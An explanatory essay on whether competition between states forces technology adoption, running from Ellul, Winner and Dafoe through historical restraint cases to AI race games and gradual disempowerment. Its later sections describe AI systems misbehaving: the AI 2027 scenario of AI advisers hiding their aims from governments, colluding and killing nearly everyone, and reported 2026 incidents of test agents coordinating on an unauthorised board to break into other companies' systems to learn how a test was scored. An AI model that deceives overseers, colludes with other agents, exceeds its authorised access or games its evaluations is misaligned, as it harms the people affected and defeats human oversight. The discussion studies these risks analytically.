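Since the 1950s, several writers have argued that people can lose control of technology even when no machine is intelligent, because no one is willing to accept the consequences of refusing it. For example, a government that finds its officers approving whatever a warning computer proposes can change the procedure or scrap the computer, but it may do neither because a rival with a similar machine might gain from its hesitation. These writers have disagreed about why refusing a technology has such consequences.

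### Ellul and Winner

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the broadest version of the claim in *La Technique* (1954), published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient available, so the word covers accounting and advertising as well as machines. Ellul argued that once people compare methods only by efficiency, nobody really chooses between them, because a calculation shows which is best and anyone who prefers another soon has to give way. He also argued that each technique creates problems that require further techniques, so the whole body of techniques grows without anybody directing it.

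One of Ellul's examples was the police. A police force will catch more criminals if it knows where people live, whom they meet and how they spend their time. It cannot tell in advance who will commit a crime, so it has to watch everybody. Ellul thought that police methods would therefore lead to supervision of the whole nation, even if no party or government wanted a police state.

Britain had recently gone the other way. It had introduced identity cards in 1939, and the police went on demanding them after the war. In 1950 a motorist called Clarence Willcock refused to show his, and the judges who heard his appeal criticised the police for asking. The government abolished the cards in February 1952, although the police found them useful. Ellul could have replied that one retreat does not stop a trend, and British police now have cameras and databases that nobody had in 1952. But that reply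 describes a tendency that people can resist, and he accepted as much in his foreword to the American edition. He wrote there that the course of events might change if enough people became aware of the threat. (He also mentioned a general war and the intervention of God.)

Ellul did not adequately explain why a less efficient method has to lose out to a more efficient one. For example, a police force with poor records catches fewer burglars, but no rival force takes over its town.

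The American political theorist Langdon Winner looked for an explanation inside large organisations. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. An organisation with an expensive system looks for uses for it, rather than starting with a task and choosing a tool. The organisation may lobby the officials who regulate it, encourage people to want what it produces, or discover a crisis that only it can solve.

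NASA was still building the space shuttle when Winner wrote, and the shuttle's history fits his description well. In 1969 the agency wanted a permanent space station and a reusable shuttle to supply it. President Nixon approved only the shuttle, in January 1972. With no station to supply, NASA promoted the shuttle as a cheap way to launch satellites, and the government agreed to use it for nearly all of its satellites, including military ones. The shuttle turned out to be expensive and never made more than nine flights in a year. President Reagan approved a station in 1984, partly at NASA's urging, and the shuttle eventually supplied one, as NASA had originally planned.

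People with careers and contracts to protect made these adjustments, so explaining the example does not require assuming that technology has a logic of its own. They were also reversible. The government moved most satellites back to ordinary rockets after the Challenger disaster of 1986, and NASA retired the shuttle in 2011.

Winner's remedy was a form of Luddism. He proposed that people deliberately disconnect or dismantle a technical system for a while to find out how much they depended on it and whether they wanted it back. A family can unplug its television with little risk, but it is much more dangerous for a country to switch off its radar while a hostile neighbour keeps its own running.

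### Do machines make history?

The American economist Robert Heilbroner had already tried to work out how much of technological determinism was true. His *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) starts from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner divided this into two questions, whether technology develops in a fixed order and whether a given technology imposes a particular kind of society.

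Heilbroner thought technologies develop in a roughly fixed order, at least in societies that want to develop technology for production. He noted that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that technology rarely leaps ahead; nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. More fundamentally, he argued, a machine depends on the knowledge and skills of its time. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that did useful work needed large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble getting a piston to fit.

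This argument is convincing about what a society cannot build yet, but it does not show that a society must build the next machine as soon as it can. A government deciding whether to adopt a technology needs to know whether it has a choice.

Heilbroner argued that technology strongly shapes how people work. A craftsman with hand tools could work at home and choose his hours, while workers in a steam-mill had to be there whenever the engine was running. But the Soviet Union used much the same machinery as capitalist countries under a very different political system. He predicted that the computer would give us "the technician and the bureaucrat", but said he could not tell whether it would also give us the capitalist or the commissar.

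Heilbroner called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James, and gave several objections to stronger forms of determinism. The manufacture of interchangeable parts began in France and then England but did not become established in either. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters, which counted against engineers' claim that the typewriter had brought women into offices.

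Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism belongs to one historical period, which he called "high capitalism and low socialism". In that period, markets had released technical change, but the institutions that might guide it were still rudimentary. On this view, governments could regain some choice by building better institutions. But he deliberately left military technology out of his essay, and a government's institutions cannot regulate a foreign army.

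### The bicycle and the race

Historians and sociologists of technology have mostly objected even to soft determinism. They argue that groups of people choose and contest technologies, and that a design looks inevitable only after one group has won. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the best-known case for this in 1984, using the bicycle as their example. In the 1870s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle partly because it was dangerous, while women and older men wanted a safer one. These groups disagreed about what counted as a good bicycle, so there was no single most efficient design to calculate.

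When the air-filled tyre appeared in 1888, its makers offered it as a solution to vibration. Sporting cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until riders with air-filled tyres began to win races.

The history of the bicycle mostly supports Pinch and Bijker, since people with different aims wanted different machines. But competition ended the argument about tyres among racing cyclists, because a rider who kept solid tyres on principle would lose. Competition can settle a disagreement about technology without changing anyone's mind about what is pleasant or beautiful.

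FPRI's *War and Technology* (2009) argues that weapons, like other technologies, do good or harm depending on how people choose to use them. But a government may have many options for using a weapon and still feel that it has to own one. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, notes that military historians have generally avoided the debate, although soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative.

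Winner later complained that scholars who stressed choice were ignoring how everyone else talked about technology. In an essay quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), he granted that their ideas were useful for reconstructing past choices but found them "distinctly impotent" for current problems. The article gives Senator Bernie Sanders as an example of a politician who speaks of AI as a force acting on society from outside, citing a 2025 video. In the same video, however, Sanders called for a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the rich, so he evidently thought politics could still change the outcome.

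The belief that a technology is inevitable can also help bring it about. Dotson (2015) links this belief to an "antidemocratic slant" in technological determinism, because citizens who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to argue about it.

### Dafoe's attempt to reconcile the two sides

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that both sides could be right at different scales. Inside a firm, a town or a ministry, people argue over designs, and the result often depends on who has more power. But firms and states also compete with one another. Those that adopt technologies that increase their wealth or military strength gain resources, and the others copy them, fall behind or, in the worst case, cease to exist. Over decades, the surviving societies therefore come to use similar technologies, even though people disputed every step. Dafoe called this military-economic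 adaptationism. It resembles the selection among machines that Samuel Butler imagined, except that competition selects whole societies along with their machines.

Countries had many choices about individual railway lines, but a great power had little choice about whether to build a network. Nineteenth-century governments and companies disagreed about the distance between the rails, who should own the lines and which towns they should serve. Spain and Russia chose wider tracks than most of their neighbours, and still have them. But by 1900 every great power had built a large railway network, and none could have fought a major land war without one.

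Dafoe's thesis explains why the less efficient method loses, which Ellul's did not. It also makes a more limited prediction, since it implies that societies should be free to differ where nobody competes or where a technology adds little to wealth or power.

### Two states and fifty years

A simple calculation shows how strong the pressure could be. Suppose two states start with equal output. One adopts a technology and grows at 5% a year, while the other refuses it and grows at 3%. After *n* years the adopter's share of their combined output is

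1.05ⁿ / (1.05ⁿ + 1.03ⁿ).

| Years | Adopter's output (start = 1) | Refuser's output (start = 1) | Adopter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 55% |
| 25 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 62% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 4.4 | 72% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 19.2 | 87% |

With an advantage of only two percentage points a year, the adopter holds about 72% of the total after fifty years. The other state's output has more than quadrupled, so it has not become poorer. Its smaller share is dangerous only if the adopter might use its wealth to threaten it, for example by buying a larger army.

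The result also depends on the advantage lasting. After 15 years, the adopter's share would stay at 57% if the technology stopped giving extra growth, or if the other state copied it and also grew at 5%. The first case counts against Dafoe's thesis, because the other state can keep refusing the technology and fall only moderately behind. The second supports it, because the state gives up that freedom to avoid falling further behind, which limits the adopter's lead but makes the technology more widespread.

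A state could go without the technology for much longer if it had an ally. If the refuser joins a third state of the same size that also grows at 3%, the pair will produce more than the adopter for the first 36 years. Combined output overstates their strength, because allies do not always fight for one another, but they would still have about a generation to reconsider and adopt the technology.

The calculation also assumes that the two states reach no agreement. They stay equal whether both refuse the technology or both adopt it, but in fifty years each becomes 4.4 times richer if they refuse and much richer than that if they adopt. They would therefore have no reason to refuse a technology that only raised output. An agreement to refuse it makes sense only if the technology is also dangerous enough to outweigh the growth. Each state would then fear that the other might cheat. With these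 growth rates, a state that cheated would be about 2% ahead after one year and 10% after five, which would give the other plenty of time to notice and respond unless the technology let its owner win a war within a week.

Real advantages may take even longer to appear. Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of Power* (2023), argue that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, affect military strength broadly but with a delay, and partly by raising civilian productivity. A government can therefore often wait and see with little immediate risk. But if it waits for proof on the battlefield, its rival may already have spent decades training engineers and building factories.

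States can also respond to competition that barely exists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. Technology and Society credits the letter with starting the events that led to the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany. It adds that Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. The letter probably mattered less than this suggests, since the American government spent little on the work until a British report concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. But American scientists and officials feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and that fear was enough to make refusing to build one seem reckless.

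### Did Japan give up the gun?

If competition always decided which technologies states kept, they would never give up a useful one. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology, though he says many need further study. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on Verfassungsblog, he observes that many people at the time had thought these technologies would inevitably be developed. In each case, restraint could have lasted because competition was weak, the technology was of little use, or states agreed on limits. Only agreed limits would give much hope to governments that want to restrain a powerful technology while they are competing.

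The most famous case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it from 1603 to 1868. Japanese armies had used firearms in large numbers in the civil wars of the 1500s. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese then returned to swords and lived almost without guns for more than two centuries.

Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have firmly rejected this account. A 1588 order required peasants to hand over their weapons, including guns, but officials used it mainly to stop them from carrying swords, which marked the warrior class. Peasants kept guns for hunting and for driving boar and deer away from crops. In 1687, peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number of guns peasants held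 rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641. Even after a large armed uprising in 1637 and 1638, one new lord gave confiscated guns back to the villagers.

According to Enomoto, people limited the use of guns far more than their ownership. Lords and peasants had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, and protesting villagers generally fired guns only as signals. Villages also decided who could have a gun, and one village took a gun away from a man it considered selfish.

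Perrin's claim about firearm manufacture is better supported, since production declined sharply. Alexander Astroth, quoted in the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), argues that the shogunate deliberately ended the production and improvement of firearms, and that peace had not made them irrelevant. The effects of policy and peace are hard to separate because the government that controlled the gunmakers had also imposed the peace. The Tokugawa had defeated their main domestic rivals by 1615, and Japan fought no major foreign war for more than two hundred years, so the shogunate faced little military competition at home or abroad.

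Elsewhere, guns arrived among rivals who were still fighting. Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper that contrasts Japan, where institutions contained firearms, with West Africa and Native American nations in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, where the gun trade led to escalating violence. In the paper's theory, a society's prosperity before the weapons arrived also matters, so weak competition may not be the whole explanation for Japan.

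When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's shogunate and domains hurried to buy and copy modern weapons. Their response fits Dafoe's thesis closely, but the case also shows that a large country could neglect a military technology for two centuries.

Heilbroner might have objected that a case from before industrial capitalism is weak evidence about modern states. In a later essay he argued that technical change was more contingent before markets created an "economic force field" to guide it. Maas quotes this passage in *No True Scotland* and replies that nobody has found a principled reason to exclude premodern societies from the evidence. He is right that excluding every awkward case would make determinism impossible to refute. Still, Tokugawa Japan is evidence about what happens without strong competition, and modern rivals cannot simply decide to be free of it.

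### Biological weapons and other modern cases

Biological weapons are a harder test of the idea that competition drives technology, because the Cold War powers gave them up, or promised to, while competing intensely. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them altogether, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

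The limited usefulness of biological weapons only partly explains why Nixon gave them up. Germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops, but American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that they could infect people across very large areas. The United States lost little by giving them up because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon also had a selfish reason to want a ban, since biological weapons might have given poor countries a cheap way to threaten American cities.

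The agreement worked badly. It had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992. Soviet officials behaved as Dafoe's thesis would predict, but they gained very little by cheating, and the United States did not lose the Cold War by refusing to copy them.

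Maas's other cases range from nuclear weapons to sawmills. By his count, states have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

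Some cases on Maas's list are poor evidence of restraint. Neither the Soviet computer network nor DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative ended because of worries about safety. Maas also suggests that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century because drivers thought petrol engines were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were heavy and did not take a car very far.

The American supersonic airliner project is a better example of a country choosing to drop out of a technological race. Supporters warned that the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 would take the market, and both had already flown when Congress ended the funding in March 1971. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. The next year Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on the effects of new technologies. There is no good evidence that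 Ellul's book influenced either decision, and the dispute over the airliner is a simpler explanation for the new office. The United States lost little by withdrawing, because only the British and French national airlines ever bought Concorde.

The table compares the main cases and a 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

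| Case | Was competition weak? | Was the technology of little use? | Did states agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Yes, until 1853 | No | No, the shogunate imposed the limits |
| Biological weapons | No | Partly, for states with nuclear weapons | Yes, but without inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated |
| Radiological weapons | No | Yes | No |
| Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes | Often, because an ally offered protection | No | In many cases, under a treaty of 1968 |
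| American supersonic airliner | No | Yes, commercially | No |
| Medium-range missiles, 1987 to 2019 | No | Partly, because other missiles could hit the same targets | Yes, with inspections |

A defender of Dafoe's thesis could explain every row by calling competition weak or the technology unnecessary, but that is too easy if the judgement is made only after a state has given the technology up. Maas points out that people often assume in hindsight that an abandoned project could never have worked. A fairer test is what officials believed when they decided, and they believed that biological weapons and medium-range missiles were useful.

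The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the best evidence that an agreement can hold despite competition. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. But both sides had kept submarines, bombers and longer-range missiles, so neither side's survival depended on the treaty. None of these cases shows two rivals jointly giving up a technology that both thought decisive and neither could replace.

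## Present claims that states will lose control to AI

Some researchers think that rival states will hand over so many decisions to AI that people will no longer govern. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a similar process as one of several threats to national security. Hendrycks had already argued that natural selection favours AI. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time.

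Put together, their argument has five premises.

1. A state that delegates decisions to AI gains an advantage over one that does not.
2. Rival states cannot check whether the others are holding back.
3. Each state therefore keeps delegating, and the delegated decisions accumulate.
4. A state that no longer needs its citizens' work, taxes or military service loses its main reason to serve them.
5. Nobody can reverse the process at a cost that people can bear.

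Neither work presents the argument in quite this form. If the first three premises are true, a state would depend heavily on AI, but it could still serve its citizens and be able to change course.

### What a state gains by delegating

Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind states that give more power to AI. They argue that governments also have reasons to delegate that don't depend on foreign rivals, since AI systems can process far more information than officials can. As long as the government controls them, these systems also do not take bribes, build up their own followings or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A dictator might care more about such loyalty than about any advantage abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a government that took AI out of its army would endanger the country, because the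 army would be outmatched.

But a state can use AI without delegating much to it. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more of people's work will consist of controlling AI. They expect AI's effects to take decades, because inventing a method, building it into products and getting organisations to adopt them happen at different speeds. On this view, an army could get much of the benefit by letting AI search satellite pictures while officers still choose the targets.

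AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group of forecasters, disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that people can control AI safely without first aligning it, which means making its aims match theirs. The rapid growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research supports the forecasters on speed. But an AI company is unusually willing to use AI, and its engineers can often find out within minutes whether a program works, whereas a foreign ministry may wait ten years to find out whether a treaty works.

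The advantage of letting AI make decisions is probably large where speed matters and mistakes show quickly, as in intercepting missiles or defending computer networks. It is probably much smaller in decisions about alliances or war, and a state that leaves those to people may lose very little.

### Can rivals see who is holding back?

Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium on dangerous AI would fail. Its supporters want states to stop development once a system shows hazardous abilities, such as hacking, but armies want those abilities. Without a way to verify compliance, each state would suspect the others of working in secret and continue its own development.

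Yet the same authors describe several ways to verify it. Satellites can easily spot an undeclared data centre. Cameras that reveal tampering could confirm that a declared centre's chips remain there, and a chip could calculate its rough location from the time signals take to reach it. They also propose an AI inspector that would read a facility's code on the spot and report only whether it was breaking the rules, so that no secrets got out. They admit this is speculative, and both governments would need to trust the inspector.

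All of these methods check what a state is building. How much a state delegates to AI is much harder to check, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer considers each recommendation or approves them all. States could therefore plausibly verify a limit on the largest AI systems without knowing how much a rival's ministries depend on the systems they already have.

Knowing more about rivals' progress might not make the race safer. *Information Hazards in AI Races* presents a mathematical model in which competitors compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety to win when they learn that they are close. Under most assumptions, races in the model are also more dangerous when a small lead is enough to decide the winner.

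### Do small delegations add up?

In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, AI begins with emails and administrative tasks, then supervises departments and runs supply chains too complicated for any person to follow, until only more AI can keep up with it. People give up authority without ever deciding to, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" that each save time or money. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire. For example, a ministry that expects AI to draft its laws will hire fewer lawyers, and will then have fewer people able to find fault with the drafts.

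*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military competition in AI does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race, but warns that wide use of AI could leave people with less control over warfare and that belief in a race could lead countries to skimp on testing. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that competition makes other risks more likely and more severe.

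Governments can, however, track how many decisions they hand to AI and pass laws that reserve some decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. They expect legal limits to work only as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. This worry is reasonable for limits on profitable activities, but it applies less to decisions that leaders want to keep for themselves, such as ordering a missile launch.

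*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people steadily lose power. People's loss of power could itself disrupt that progress. AI companies need chip factories, power stations and customers with money, and a country whose workers had lost their incomes might not keep supplying all three. A slump or a wave of riots would do great harm, but would also give governments a reason to reconsider before they had delegated everything to AI.

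### A state that does not need its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would always have to respect the votes of people without jobs. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became responsive to citizens partly because they depended on them to run the economy, pay taxes and fight. A government that needed educated workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed willing soldiers had a reason to give them political rights. If AI did most of the work and its profits supplied most of the tax revenue, the government would lose less by ignoring voters.

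The closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use it to show how a government can do without its citizens' taxes and keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing out money. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates fit this description, and their citizens have limited political power. But those citizens have not lost their income, because both governments spend generously on their schooling, health care and public-sector salaries. Norway's citizens have kept their political power as well, in a country whose democratic institutions were well established when it struck oil in 1969.

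All three countries still need people to staff their police and armed forces, and this may matter more than taxes. In August 1991 members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Soldiers in Beijing had obeyed their orders two years earlier, so human soldiers are an unreliable check on a government, but automated forces that always obeyed would remove that check.

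*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, argues that even a well-meaning state might be unable to keep serving people who contributed nothing. Its example is a pair of states run by AI. One tries to grant its people's every wish, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger, may conquer the first, and may eventually decide to dispense with its own people too.

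How much a state would be handicapped by treating its people well depends on how much they cost to support. Kulveit and colleagues put American consumer spending at around 70% of national output. If output grew a hundredfold and people consumed only as much as they do now, their share would fall to 0.7%, and a rival that spent nothing on its people would gain almost no advantage. But people would probably want more as their country got richer. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that AI systems might compete with people for land and energy, whose supply cannot grow a hundredfold.

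Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, distinguish capability from power and reject the premise that human labour "will be superfluous" in a world with superintelligent AI. The Danish and American studies that found no effect on total employment are consistent with their view, but those studies cover systems that cannot yet do most jobs, so they cannot show what a government would do if machines could.

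### Could anyone turn back?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a society dependent on AI with one dependent on its power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Over time, people would also lose the skills to take charge again. Kulveit and colleagues add that if one country alone gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose people have the least influence.

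The comparison with a power grid also suggests that a state could replace AI systems it cannot switch off. No country can switch off its grid, but many have replaced most of their old power stations without interrupting the supply. Countries can also reduce a dependence that once looked too expensive to break. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and about 15% in 2023. The change was painful, but Europe could afford it because it could buy gas from other countries. Similarly, a state could replace its AI systems with people only if it had kept enough trained people.

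The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s. It began teaching the skill again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites that ships normally use. A government could similarly preserve human judgement by making officials do some of the work without AI. It would have to keep paying for this even in years when nothing went wrong, and a finance minister looking for savings would see the staff as idle. Reversal looks possible if a government prepares early, but competition gives governments a reason not to prepare.

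### A race between two states

In a simple game, two states each choose to race or to pace, where pacing means developing AI slowly enough to test it and keep people in charge. If both pace, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Each state that races also adds a probability *q* of a disaster, which replaces both states' payoffs with −10. Whether a state does better by racing or pacing depends on *q*.

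Suppose first that the rival paces. A state that paces too gets 3, while a state that races can expect

4(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 4 − 14*q*.

Racing is therefore better if *q* is below 1/14, or about 7.1%. If the rival races, a state that also races faces a total risk of 2*q* and can expect

2(1 − 2*q*) − 10 × 2*q* = 2 − 24*q*.

A state that paces can expect a payoff of 1 − 11*q*. Racing is now better if *q* is below 1/13, or about 7.7%. The table gives one state's expected payoffs.

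| *q* | Race while rival paces | Pace while rival paces | Race while rival races | Pace while rival races | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.86 | 3.00 | 1.76 | 0.89 | Race |
| 5% | 3.30 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.45 | Race |
| 7.4% | 2.96 | 3.00 | 0.22 | 0.19 | Match the rival |
| 10% | 2.60 | 3.00 | −0.40 | −0.10 | Pace |

If each state that races adds a 5% chance of disaster, both race. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.80 and faces a 10% chance of disaster, although both could have had a payoff of 3 with no risk by pacing. They need an enforceable agreement to pace. At 7.4%, each would pace if it could see the other doing so, which makes verification valuable. At 10%, each paces whatever the other does.

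In this game, making the technology safer can make disaster more likely if it leads states to take risks they had been avoiding. If engineers cut the risk per racer from 10% to 5%, both states switch from pacing to racing, and the total chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%.

The other payoffs matter too, especially the payoff for losing. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who, they write, set three in a million as the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Suppose a state assigns −9 instead of 1 to pacing while its rival races, which makes defeat almost as bad as disaster. If its rival races, the state will now race too until *q* reaches about 48%. If its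 rival paces, the threshold stays at 7.1%. Fear of defeat therefore makes it far more important for each state to know what the other is doing.

They want to deter racing by threatening sabotage, much as states deter nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. In the game, if the pacing state has a probability *s* of crippling a lone racer's project, and success leaves both states with 2, the racer can expect 4 − 2*s*. Even if AI itself carries no risk, the racer therefore does better not to race once *s* exceeds one half. This assumes that the sabotage does not start a war, which is a large assumption because the proposal's list of possible measures runs from espionage to attacks on data centres and wider hostilities.

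Real states also differ in ability and can change their minds. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both, and examines how their willingness to cut corners depends on their relative knowledge, the trade-off between safety and performance, and their hostility to each other. The simple game leaves all of this out, but it shows why two officials with the same intelligence reports and the same values can give opposite advice if, for example, one thinks *q* is 3% and the other thinks it is 12%.

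Public arguments about AI seem to divide people in this way. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse interviews from a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that opponents mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Although the podcast guests are not officials, officials have no better way to observe *q*.

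People who expect AI to be enormously powerful may still want to race to build it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology, and concludes that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. More powerful AI would make both losing the race and a disaster worse, so expecting it does not settle whether to race.

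### AI systems as powers alongside states

Another claim is that AI systems would deal with governments as equals or superiors. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known recent version. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) describes the scenario's arms race between the United States and China, with corporate espionage and a build-up of weapons. In one of the two endings, the American and Chinese AI systems both have aims hidden from their governments. They negotiate a peace treaty and design a joint successor to enforce it. Each government believes the successor will protect its interests, but it serves the aims of the two systems and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the American system is loyal, and the Chinese one betrays Beijing in return for a share of the resources of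 space.

The idea of a bargain between machines is old. In 1962, I. J. Good imagined an American and a Russian machine joining forces, and D. F. Jones did the same in *Colossus*. *AI 2027* adds an explanation of why the governments would agree. Each trusts its own AI adviser and is tired of an expensive race.

The scenario requires many things to be true at once. The systems need lasting aims of their own, and they have to hide those aims from the people who train and test them. They also have to trust each other, although each is deceiving its own government and has good reason to expect the other to cheat. The joint successor is meant to solve this problem, since both systems can inspect its design. But if machines can verify a design that thoroughly, governments could inspect each other using machines they trust, and would have much less reason to race.

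The British political theorist David Runciman thinks people already live with artificial agents. In *The Handover* (2023) he compares AI with states and corporations, which people also built and which can act in ways no individual chose. Thomas Hobbes had called the state an "artificial man" in 1651. States and corporations outlive their members, own property and make promises that bind people not yet born. On the whole, people have become much richer and healthier under them, though states have also fought wars on a scale no individual could.

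A state can lose much of its control over an artificial agent and later recover it, as Britain did with the East India Company. In the early nineteenth century the Company had an army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India. Britain took over the Company's rule in 1858, after a rebellion in which a great many people died. But the Company consisted of people, who could resign, testify to Parliament or change sides, and its charter came from the British state. An AI system would not need human members to carry out its decisions. It would still need electricity, chips and somebody willing to connect it to important systems, and for now governments and companies control all of these.

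### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. METR found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

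People stopped the agents afterwards without unacceptable harm, so these incidents were not losses of control in the sense used for looms and warning computers. But OpenAI did not discover that its agents had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. Such a delay is tolerable after a break-in at a software company, but would not be if the agents had been running a country's air defences.

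The incidents make one part of *AI 2027* more believable because they show that many agents can work together without permission. They are much weaker evidence for the rest. Agents from a single company taking the same test had an obvious common goal, whereas an American and a Chinese system would have to find one. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents were trying to gain lasting power or bargain with a government.

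OpenAI's response counts against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models. In September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI has strong rivals, yet it gave up time and probably sales. However, the pause was short, and OpenAI did not face a threat of invasion, as a state might.

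### Racing and pacing in 2026

The usual case for racing is that someone worse will win otherwise. Time reported in 2023 that some people fear that if a careful laboratory pauses, a reckless one, perhaps in China, will decide everybody's future. Anthropic moved towards this reasoning in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In terms of the game, Anthropic had decided not to pace while a close rival raced. The policy itself made competition a condition, which is good evidence that the framing mattered. But the change also let Anthropic keep selling new models, which a company might want even if it thought the argument was weak.

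On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Outside evaluators would give each company some evidence about its rivals, which it needs if its best choice is to match them. They would reveal much less about how ministries and armies use the finished systems.

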